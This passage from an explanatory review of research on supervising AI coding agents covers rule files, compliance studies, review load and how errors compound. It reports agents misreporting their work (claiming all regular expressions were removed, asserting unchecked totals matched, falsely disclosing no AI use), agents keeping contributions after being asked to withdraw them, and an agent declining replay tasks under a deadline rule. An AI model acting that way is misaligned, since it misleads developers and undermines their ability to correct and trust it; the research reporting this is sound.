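One correction created the need for another. To stop agents on a laptop from editing outdated copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a program that synchronised the files in the background. It sometimes ran while an agent was working and created conflicts in the files, which was a different kind of failure from the one it fixed. He then made the program wait for active sessions to end.

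### Replaying old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested whether five of the fixes still made a difference. For each, he made one copy of the repository as it stood just before the fix and another with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
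| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing unsaved notes with a Git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The agent also declined one of the runs about outdated counts. Another rule required it to question non-essential work when a deadline was near, and the old deadlines in the copies looked imminent.

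Three of the four failures that the replay could test did not recur when their fixes were removed. This suggests that rules can remain after they are no longer needed, but the evidence is weak. A written ban on the dash was present in both copies, so that test covered only the automatic check. The agent never tried the destructive Git command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the test about reversed decisions removed a written rule and gave the agent a chance to make the old mistake. Three runs are also too few to show that the mistake has stopped, since a mistake that occurs in 30% of sessions would be absent from all three about a third of the time. The original failures had also happened with other models or another agent tool, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of a newer model.

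A rule may also never have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did attempt the task about time estimates, and it overestimated in two of three runs whether or not it had the rule.

Rules that no longer help still take up room in the context window, and people have to maintain them. The repository's rule text grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in six weeks, even though Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cut it by a third along the way. Every change to a rule also needed his approval. Testing old rules could be cheap by comparison, since the 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and about $3.55 of computing, but the study gives no figure for the human time needed to prepare the tests.

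### Writing down what the agent keeps forgetting

Stale instructions also cause trouble in ordinary software. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes how a chemist with little background in software engineering built a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, working part-time over 70 days and 283 sessions. By the end, the project had about 26,200 lines of instructions and reference documents for agents, roughly one line for every four lines of code.

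These instructions had three layers. Every session loaded a main rule file of about 660 lines. Nineteen other files each turned the agent into a specialist in an area such as networking, and agents consulted 34 reference documents on individual parts of the program as needed. Vasilopoulos usually added a specialist after repeatedly explaining the same thing or failing to solve the same kind of problem. In effect, this shifted the human work from correcting agents to maintaining their rules.

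The upkeep took one to two hours a week, or about two to four minutes per session. It roughly breaks even if it prevents one six-minute correction in every two sessions, but Vasilopoulos didn't count corrections, so we don't know how much time the upkeep saved. One document about saving the game came up in 74 sessions, none of which produced a bug in that part of the program. This is encouraging, but there is no comparison with similar sessions that lacked the document.

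At least twice, agents followed outdated documents and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the agent calculated combat damage from data that the project had stopped using. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos caught both problems in the session where they occurred but had to work out the cause by hand.

The hardest bug in the account made two players' computers calculate different results for the same event. Five attempts failed to find its full cause. The debugging session filled the context window five times and involved 84 code edits before the networking specialist identified three separate faults. Vasilopoulos credits the detailed instructions in the specialist's file, but the developer had already narrowed the problem by studying logs, so it is unclear how much the file helped.

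*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an account on a New York University website, describes a less organised project. The author spent at least 15 hours a day writing Python programs to analyse code in a specialised language, mainly with Claude Code. The author began each new module with a CLAUDE.md file stating the goal and what to avoid. The agent often did not read the file or seemed to forget it, so the author repeated the relevant parts in the chat.

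One dispute concerned regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The agent used them to guess what a word meant in the analysed code, but they were unreliable for this. When the author told it to remove them all, it left some in place and reported that all of them were gone. Eventually, the author stopped the agent whenever a regular expression appeared and inspected the code before letting it continue.

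The author estimates that the project would have taken about a month without agents. With them it took two weeks at 15 hours a day, or 210 hours, while a month of eight-hour workdays is about 175 hours. The agents brought the finish date forward, but on those assumptions they didn't reduce the hours of human work. If the author would have worked 15-hour days for the whole month, the agents saved more than half the hours. The author doesn't say which schedule the estimate assumes.

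### Did corrections grow faster than output?

The four projects with figures count such different things that their totals can't be ranked.

| Project | What the count includes | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyot's modelling tool | Human turns that correct an agent mistake | 57 | About 65 active hours |
| Wang and colleagues' translations | Human replies to requests for help | 29 | About 291 hours of agent work |
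| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository | Recorded agent failures | 118 | Mostly six weeks |
| Vasilopoulos's simulation | Human prompts of every kind | 2,801 | 283 sessions |

Corrections grow faster than output if the number per accepted change, or per feature, rises as a project goes on. If a project needed six corrections for ten changes in one month and 12 for 20 in the next, the rate would stay at 0.6 per change. If it needed 18 in the second month, the rate would rise to 0.9. No such comparison is reported for the four projects or in the New York University account. Amyot has published the labels for each turn, so someone could compare the number of corrections in each period with the number of changes completed.

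The translation project comes closest to a test, because its log records the step at which each intervention occurred. Interventions did not rise steadily with program size. The largest program, with about 23,000 lines of C, needed 11, but one with 8,000 lines needed eight and one with 17,000 needed only four. Interventions also did not become more frequent as the translation of the largest program grew. Five of the ten in that phase came while the Rust version supported only a few features, and two of the five later ones dealt with technical failures.

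This is weak evidence against runaway growth, at least in a project with good tests and small steps. The numbers are tiny, and the person sometimes told the system to handle similar requests itself in future, which would reduce later interventions even if the agents went wrong just as often.

In a larger sample of work over a shorter span, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*. They found no human intervention in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, the median pull request involved two rounds of work between the developer and the agent. The agent's run after the first intervention was 8.4 minutes shorter than the one before it, and later interventions did not significantly change the length.

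The agent's runs don't get longer with successive corrections, as they probably would if each correction typically left a bigger mess than the last. Sohail and colleagues explain that many interventions are small, focused requests. But a short run can follow a long review, and some developers had to repeat a request or continue the work in another pull request. Counting corrections separately for each pull request would split such work into several short cases and hide how much correction the whole job needed.

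## What rule files, commits and reviews show about compliance

Public repositories keep old versions of their rule files along with the commits that agents made under them. Researchers can therefore compare the commits with the rules, even when nobody complained.

### How a written rule becomes a check

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of rule files with 6,541 commits made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories.

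A language model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the rule files. It kept the 6,552 that were explicit, asked for something concrete, and could be checked by looking at the changed files or the commit message. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the finished files look the same whether or not the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code for style problems and likely errors.

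For each remaining instruction, the model described what a compliant commit would look like. For example, if a rule requires camelCase for method names, as in "dueDate", every method name that the commit adds or changes must fit that pattern. A second model then wrote ten candidate scripts to check compliance with the instruction, and ten pairs of invented commits, each with one commit that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script classified at least 60% of the same pairs correctly. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.

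They then ran each script on the agent commits made while that version of the rule file was in effect, skipping commits that changed no files of the relevant type. Half the scripts had no suitable commits to check, which left 2,053 instructions, or 14% of the original candidates.

### Rules followed always or never

The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate near the average. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every applicable commit. For 37.3% they complied in none, and for the remaining 8.3% they complied in some.

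Part of this split comes from small samples. Half the instructions had three or fewer applicable commits, and 540 had just one, which can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were followed always or never. If agents had a 60% chance of following each instruction each time, at most 9% of those instructions would show this pattern. Either agents treat some rules very differently from others, or some of the scripts always return the same result.

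Faulty scripts are a serious possibility. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) tested for the right behaviour. The most common fault was to treat an example in the rule file as the requirement itself. If a rule requires lower-case file names "such as orders.py", a faulty script might check for a file called orders.py, and nearly every commit would fail. If the same share of the 2,053 scripts were faulty and every fault produced a false "never", that would account for about 590 of the 766 instructions that agents apparently never followed.

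The true number is probably well below that, because scripts also err in the agent's favour. About 62% of the accepted scripts report a pass when a commit contains nothing relevant to the rule. The researchers filter by file type to exclude such commits, but a rule about database queries can still "pass" on a Python file that contains no queries. Voria and colleagues can't say which kind of error is larger, so the 37.3% is at best a rough guide to how many rules agents ignore.

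Even a correct script doesn't show that the rule caused the behaviour. Agents would follow many common naming conventions without being told.

Compliance also varied with the subject of the instruction. The table gives the seven largest groups.

| Subject | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
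| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Building only | 48 | 67.5% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When the researchers excluded instructions with few applicable commits, only the gap between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant. Development process, which includes commit formats and branch names, has the lowest average in the table, but only seven of its instructions had five or more applicable commits.

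Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained under the stricter evidence requirements, but its lead over Codex didn't. Each agent worked in different projects with different rule files, so Copilot may have had easier rules to follow.

### What a finished commit leaves out

In the invented shop session, the developer had the edit to the old migration undone. If the developer committed the work only at the end, the commit would look as if the agent had left the migrations folder alone, even though the developer had to correct it. The commit also wouldn't show whether the agent followed the rule about running the tests, which the developer had to repeat, because test runs leave no trace in the code. A commit can also break a rule because the developer asked for an exception. Compliance in commits therefore depends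 on both the agent and its supervisor, and the rate can be high even when the supervisor has to do a lot of correcting.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* by recording everything an agent does while it works unsupervised. They turned 823 mandatory policies from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into automatic checks. Many of these policies are specific to one project. Django, for example, requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. They then had agents using four models, each in two harnesses, attempt 500 tasks that required fixing a problem and preparing a complete pull request.

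The agents broke 43.1% of the policies that applied to their work. In runs that solved the task, they broke an average of 7.7 out of about 22.6 policies, or roughly a third. There were too few unsolved runs to explain the difference, so the two figures probably weight policies differently. One agent's patch for Django passed every test but checked true-or-false values with a kind of assertion that the project's guidelines rule out for that purpose.

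In solved runs, 50.3% of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as committing without running the test suite. A reviewer who sees only the finished pull request would miss them. Only 73 of the 823 checks rely on the record of the agent's actions, so a small number of procedural rules appear to account for a large share of the violations.

These rates also depend on the quality of the checks. Two experienced engineers accepted 87.2% of 150 sampled checks, but 64% of all checks only approximate the policy they represent. The policies come from each project's latest documentation, while the tasks come from older versions of the code. An agent that copied the style of the surrounding files could therefore break a rule the project adopted later.

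### Finding a rule and following it

The agents in Dang and colleagues' study often broke policies they had never read. The prompt told them where to find the contributor documentation and asked them to read it before starting. They tried to open it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent couldn't process the page.

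The researchers then put all of a project's policies into one local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and average compliance rose by about nine percentage points, to between 64% and 67% depending on the harness. The share of tasks they solved hardly changed.

How much the file helped depended on the kind of rule. In one of the two harnesses, compliance with commit conventions rose from 63% to 90%. An agent can't guess a project's commit format but can easily follow one it has read. Compliance with language and framework style barely changed from 84%, presumably because the models had already learned it in training. Compliance with rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, rose only from 21% to 31%.

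Open-source projects have adopted rules on AI-assisted contributions because agents can produce plausible changes with little effort, but people still have to review them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four kinds of these rules on 106 issues from 49 repositories. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the harness didn't load the relevant file automatically, the agents opened it in 12 of 347 runs.

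The researchers also tried quoting the rule in AGENTS.md. Separately, they tried following a violation with one message that named the broken rule and asked the agent to fix its submission. The ranges show the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

| What the rule requires | No help | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one message about the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
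| Running the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refusing to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leaving a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule made almost no difference to whether agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4% of runs without the quotation and 8% with it, but always did so after being told it had skipped them. It was clearly able to run the checks, but the standing instruction wasn't enough to make it do so. Supervisors may therefore still need to correct the agent after writing the rule down, and a person or program still has to notice the omission. In the experiment, the agent received a correct message after every violation, which a busy developer can't provide.

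Some disclosures were false. Agents using GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. A reviewer who only checks that the disclosure section is filled in would accept both.

Without help, no agent refused to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions. This is less surprising given that the user had asked for a fix, and under the AGENTS.md convention a user's request overrides the rule file. The agents also only prepared pull requests, so in normal use a person could still decide not to submit them. But neither fact explains why the agents usually kept their contributions after the researchers directly asked them to withdraw. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which withdrew most often, did so in only 7 of 30.

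Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it. The results fit that conclusion, but the study tested only one kind of undoing. In ordinary sessions, developers routinely ask agents to revert an edit, and the user's request agrees with the rule. The results on whether agents leave a step to a person come from only nine or ten runs per agent.

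### Rule upkeep and growing files

Developers often respond to an agent's mistake by adding a rule. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 99 developers in which 78% said they changed rules to correct AI errors, typically by adding a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule.

The same study classified 1,540 changes to rules in public repositories and found a different pattern. The most common changes expanded the context given to the agent (29%) or made it more detailed (27%). The two results don't necessarily conflict. If an agent displays the wrong time and the developer adds "all times are stored in UTC", the developer would call this correcting an error, but the commit would show only added information. The survey also counted developers rather than changes.

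Cai and colleagues found that across 160 rule changes, average compliance in the project's files rose from 49% before the change to 72% after it. This is encouraging, but they did not compare these rules with similar ones that stayed the same, so the changes may not explain the whole rise. Developers are most likely to change a rule when compliance is unusually poor, and they may fix the offending code by hand at the same time.

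In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 individual instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. At its peak, the average rule file had 226% more instructions than its first version.

That average overstates how much a typical file grew. Among files with more than one version, the median growth was 19%. A few files that started very small can produce such a gap. For example, if nine files each grow by 20% and a tenth goes from 5 instructions to 107, average growth is 222%. About 64% of the repositories with several versions gained instructions over time, and 27% lost some. At the last recorded version, the median file had 39 instructions, and the longest tenth had at least 131.

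Old instructions tend to stay in rule files. In the best-fitting model, the chance that someone would delete a particular instruction halved about every three commits to the file. If that pattern continued, about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added a rule and can no longer tell whether removing it is safe. Testing one rule at a time may not settle the question, because two rules might prevent the same error. Removing either one would then do no harm, but removing both would bring the error back. In the worst case, ruling out every such combination in a file of 39 rules would mean testing about 550 billion versions of it. A recorded reason would make the decision much easier, but only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

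This explanation is an inference, because the study could not measure what maintainers remember. People were 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as other people's, which fits the explanation but could also reflect reluctance to remove a colleague's rule. Another possible explanation is that people delete bad rules early and the good ones remain, but the version of this idea that Chakrabarti tested fitted the data poorly.

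Rule files do shrink, but mostly in large rewrites. Commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions accounted for about two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared. In the 52 files that could be followed for ten commits before and after such a rewrite, growth resumed, but ten commits later the median file was still 61% shorter than just before the rewrite. Chakrabarti's claim that prompts grow until agents stop working therefore goes beyond the evidence. Of 1,018 descriptions of these rewrites, 5% mentioned that the file had become too long, and none mentioned that it had stopped working.

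Together, the two studies suggest a cycle in which an agent makes a mistake, the developer adds a prohibition, the file gets longer, and the prohibition stays after everybody has forgotten the reason for it. Neither study follows any one rule through all these steps. The single repository with a ledger of 118 failures comes closer, since its rule text tripled in six weeks and some of its old rules may no longer have been needed.

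The cycle would reinforce itself if longer files also led agents to make more mistakes, but Chakrabarti's own figures don't clearly show that they do. In 11 repositories, mass rewrites cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27. On tasks reconstructed from those projects, agents met 42.1% of the relevant requirements with the old files and 37.5% with the new ones. The rewrites had apparently removed some useful instructions too. The sample was small and language models judged the results. Controlled experiments better separate the effect of a file's length from that of its content.

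A longer rule file takes more upkeep, whatever its effect on the agent, and the people maintaining it often don't know what prompted each rule. Some of this effort may be going into the wrong rules. Cai and colleagues found that developers considered constraints on a program's architecture highly important, but the 7,310 rules in their repositories were mostly about workflow and code formatting. Automatic tools can already enforce much of the formatting.

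### Whether rule files help

The benefits of rule files depend on what researchers measure. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens in repositories with an AGENTS.md file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that rule files didn't significantly improve agents' success on coding tasks. As Voria and colleagues summarize it, success was slightly lower with files written by a language model and slightly higher with files written by developers, while costs were about 20% higher.

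The two studies may have reached different results on cost because their rule files contained different kinds of instructions. Directions for finding and building the code can save the agent a lot of searching, while a requirement for more tests adds work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to test and explore more thoroughly, so part of the extra cost may have come from work that the projects wanted. How the text reaches the agent may also matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that the efficiency study didn't control for this, and compares loading the whole file with giving the agent a hint about where to look for information.

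Gloaguen and colleagues' view that agents follow instructions well seems at odds with the 59.8% average compliance in Voria and colleagues' data. The gap may come partly from the kinds of instruction each study checked. One of the main signs of compliance in Gloaguen and colleagues' study was that agents used tools much more often when the rule file named them. An instruction to use a named tool is simple, and following it helps with the task. Many of the conventions that Voria and colleagues checked do nothing to help an agent finish.

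Success on coding tasks is also a poor measure of a rule file's value to a supervisor. A convention about commit messages, for example, can't make a failing program pass its tests. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, giving agents the policies improved compliance by about nine points but didn't improve task success, so measuring only task success would have missed this benefit.

Neither study measured how many corrections a rule file prevents, which is the most relevant outcome for oversight. A 20% increase in computing cost could be worthwhile. Suppose a run costs $2, so the file adds 40 cents, and a correction takes six minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, or $6. Preventing one correction in every 15 runs would then cover the extra computing cost. The file would have to prevent more corrections to cover the time spent on upkeep as well.

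### One reviewer for most changes

When a rule fails to prevent a departure, the next chance to catch it is usually review. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools. They accepted less than 44% of what the Cursor editor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to clean it up. One developer complained of having "more to fix up, in terms of code conventions, code style".

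In screen recordings of 44 issues, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they were allowed to use AI. The tools and models date from early 2025, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence about current agents. The share of time spent on review may well be higher now, because agents write more of the code and leave people less other work to do.

Most projects leave that review to one person. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests. These were opened between May and July 2025 in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). In 78.9% of cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's code and made any further changes. The share is close to 90% if it includes cases in which one person reviewed the code without editing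 it.

Relying on a single reviewer is reasonable when a project has few agent pull requests, and the median repository had only one or two in the three months. But small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests also usually relied on a single reviewer. A few very active projects raised the average among repositories with one to five contributors to 50.2. Raida told Help Net Security that the extra volume had not necessarily led teams to share the reviewing more widely.

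Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. These similar rates don't show that one reviewer catches as much as several, because single reviewers mostly handled new features, while groups more often handled repairs. A careless reviewer would also merge more, and the study didn't track how much of the merged code people later reverted or fixed.

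One person's time limits how much review a project can do, however many agents it runs. A maintainer with five hours a week for review can read 15 changes at 20 minutes each. If agents produce 25, either ten wait each week or the average review must fall to 12 minutes. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, agents typically broke seven or eight project policies in each task they solved, and about half of the violations left no sign in the finished change. A reviewer with 12 minutes would have to find the other half while also checking that the code works.

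## Experiments on how one error leads to more

An error that gets past review stays in the project and may cause others. Researchers can't tell from session logs whether it does, because difficult projects also tend to have many errors. They can test this by planting an error, or letting one persist, and comparing the outcome with runs that lack it.

### One feature, four kinds of follow-on error

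Suppose the developer of the invented online shop asks an agent to add refunds. The agent's code for card refunds pays back the full price, ignoring any discount the customer received. The agent then writes the code for refunds by voucher and bank transfer, with its earlier work still in the conversation, and makes the same mistake in both.

The agent also assumes that each order has at most one refund, so it adds a single refund field to the order record. The developer later mentions that customers often return items from one order on different days. The agent then adds a second refund field instead of switching to a list of refunds.

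A week later, the developer opens a new session and asks for a monthly refund report. The agent has no record of the earlier conversation, but it finds two refund fields and writes code that checks both. Every later feature that deals with refunds will need similar code, and all of it will fail when a customer returns items three times.

The agent then says that the report's totals match the payment records, although it never compared them. The developer believes this and spends two days building an export for the accountants from the report. When an accountant notices that some refunds exceed what customers paid, the export needs repair too.

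| Follow-on error | In the example | What carries it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated mistake | Discounts ignored for three payment methods | The agent's earlier output in the conversation |
| Persistent assumption | A second refund field instead of a list | The agent's early guess in the conversation |
| Work on a poor design | Every refund feature has to check two fields | The code |
| Work on a false report | An export built on wrong amounts | The developer's belief |

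Starting a new session removes the earlier messages, but it leaves the code and the developer's false belief as they were.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

The refund agent might have made the same mistake three times even without seeing its earlier code, so the repetition alone is weak evidence that one error led to the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the effect of earlier mistakes directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Their prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

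Almost every model got the first turn right, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would finish 15 turns without a mistake about 86% of the time.

Accuracy in individual turns also fell as the task went on. The growing length of the conversation and the mistakes accumulating in it could both have contributed. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format, either all correct or with a chosen share wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that one mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

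When the history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell for the large models too. Every version of the history was the same length, so the planted mistakes must have caused the drop. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn in training to produce likely continuations of text, and a conversation full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

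Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every past answer was wrong. Asking models not trained to reason this way to work step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to recheck their previous total gave mixed results.

Most coding agents now run on models that think, so repeated mistakes of this kind may be a smaller problem than they were in 2025. However, the planted-error test covered only one family of thinking models, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were included only in a separate test of how many additions a model can do in a single turn.

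Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in descriptions of failed agent runs. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled it. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent that repeats a mistake only because the task is hard would look the same. None of the three benchmarks tests coding.

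### The number of steps and the length of the text

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Nine models did three kinds of task: tracking account balances, following a variable as its value changed, and making a series of edits to a short string. Each task ran in three versions with the same operations. The model received one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all the instructions in a single prompt.

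Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and 50% with the shortened one. With everything in one prompt, the odds fell by about 33%, which was not significantly different from the drop with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier working, which it may have needed. In the other two versions, the text grew along with the number of steps, so their results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of step count. In the running-total experiment, keeping only the last few turns improved accuracy, but the latest total contained almost everything the model needed from earlier turns. A coding agent usually needs more of its history than the latest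 result.

In a fourth task, agents used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models succeeded in every trial with two steps, but none succeeded in more than a third of trials with 16. One large model, Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded in every trial with four steps but in only 13% of trials with 16.

Accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of this drop may come from one error that persists rather than from errors causing more errors. If a model gets an account balance wrong early on, its later balances can be wrong even if it carries out every later operation properly.

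These results carry over to coding only loosely. In the synthetic tasks, one wrong step usually ruins the answer, whereas a coding agent that opens the wrong file can then open the right one. The tasks also have no equivalent of a failing test or a compiler error to reveal a mistake. In 21% of runs, the model wrote something the software couldn't interpret as a valid action. A coding harness would often return an error message and let the model try again. The models are also small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

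The study's forecasts for longer tasks are best ignored. Mittal predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from a per-step reliability of 0.61, but the paper's formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

### Early assumptions that survive new facts

A model can also go wrong by guessing what a person wants before the person has finished explaining. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. One arithmetic problem became a question about how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages about how many snowballs he makes, how many he wants and how many melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

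Fifteen models attempted each request ten times in each form, across six kinds of task. Average scores fell from about 90% with the complete request to 65% with the pieces. Relative to each model's original score, the average loss across all models and tasks was 39%. The table gives scores for writing Python functions.

| Model | Complete request | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 70.9% |
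| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 72.6% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 65.6% |

The scoring favoured the split requests, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave one correct answer, and a longer conversation offered more chances. Splitting the text also lost little information, since models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message scored 95% as well as they did with the original request.

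The best evidence that earlier answers interfere with later ones comes from a further test, in which the simulated user restated every piece of information in one message at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it saw the same list in a fresh conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to offer complete solutions too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep building on those solutions after the facts had changed, as the refund agent did when it added a second field.

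The models became somewhat less able and much less predictable. Scores in their best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same request more than doubled. Two developers could therefore give an agent the same details in the same order and get results of very different quality.

Splitting a task into steps doesn't always make the result less accurate. Translating a document a few sentences at a time was as accurate as translating it all at once, because new sentences don't require changes to the old ones. The same is probably true when a developer asks for several independent functions in turn, but not when they keep adding conditions to the same function.

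The loss in real coding sessions may be smaller or larger than in this experiment. The simulated user never told the model that an answer was wrong, and the models couldn't run their code or look anything up. An agent with access to the shop's database might have noticed that customers often return items separately. But real users don't always mention every requirement, which could make the loss larger.

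All 15 models have since been replaced. The two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, although thinking had protected the Qwen3 models from planted mistakes in the running-total task. The difference may be that thinking can help a model redo a sum but can't reveal that it has guessed wrongly about what somebody wants. Laban and Hayashi also found that the two thinking models wrote answers about a third longer than the others did, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

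### Code built on earlier code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of poor design by making agents build on their own earlier decisions. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but none of the earlier conversation, so errors can spread only through the code.

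One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and then another three languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has a lot to rewrite.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. That score makes the later work look worse than it was, because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests. If an agent makes a mistake at the second of five checkpoints and never repairs it, it fails the remaining three even if all the code it adds later is correct. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests were counted.

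Across the models, agents passed the tests of the main new features at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem, but at 35.5% by the end. The computing cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

The code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measure this partly by "structural erosion", which is high when most of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. A function's complexity depends on its number of independent paths, which increases with every "if" or loop, and on its length:

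complexity of a function = number of paths × √(lines of code)

erosion = complexity of functions with more than 10 paths / complexity of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 3 paths and 9 lines each. The large function has a complexity of 200 and the small ones have 90 in total. Erosion is the large function's share of the total, 200/290, or 69%. Erosion averaged 68% in agents' code and 34% in 473 human-written Python projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

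Comparing how fast human and agent code eroded is harder. The researchers compared checkpoints with human commits, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines.

The evidence doesn't establish that the messy code caused the later failures, because later features may be harder to build. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If complicated functions were the main cause of failure, this instruction should have helped. Other design faults could still matter, including some that would add little to the erosion score at first, such as the shop's two refund fields.

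A better test would be to replace the agent's code with a sound version halfway through a problem and see whether the remaining checkpoints went better. Orlanski and colleagues avoided this because they wanted the consequences of early decisions to build up. They cite a similar 2026 benchmark, EvoClaw, in which agents' code carried over across 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. EvoClaw starts from existing human projects, so the agents don't choose the original design.

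Agents in SlopCodeBench never saw the tests or their results. In an ordinary project, they could run the existing tests after each change and would probably find some of the old features they had broken.

### What happens when somebody plants a fault in the code

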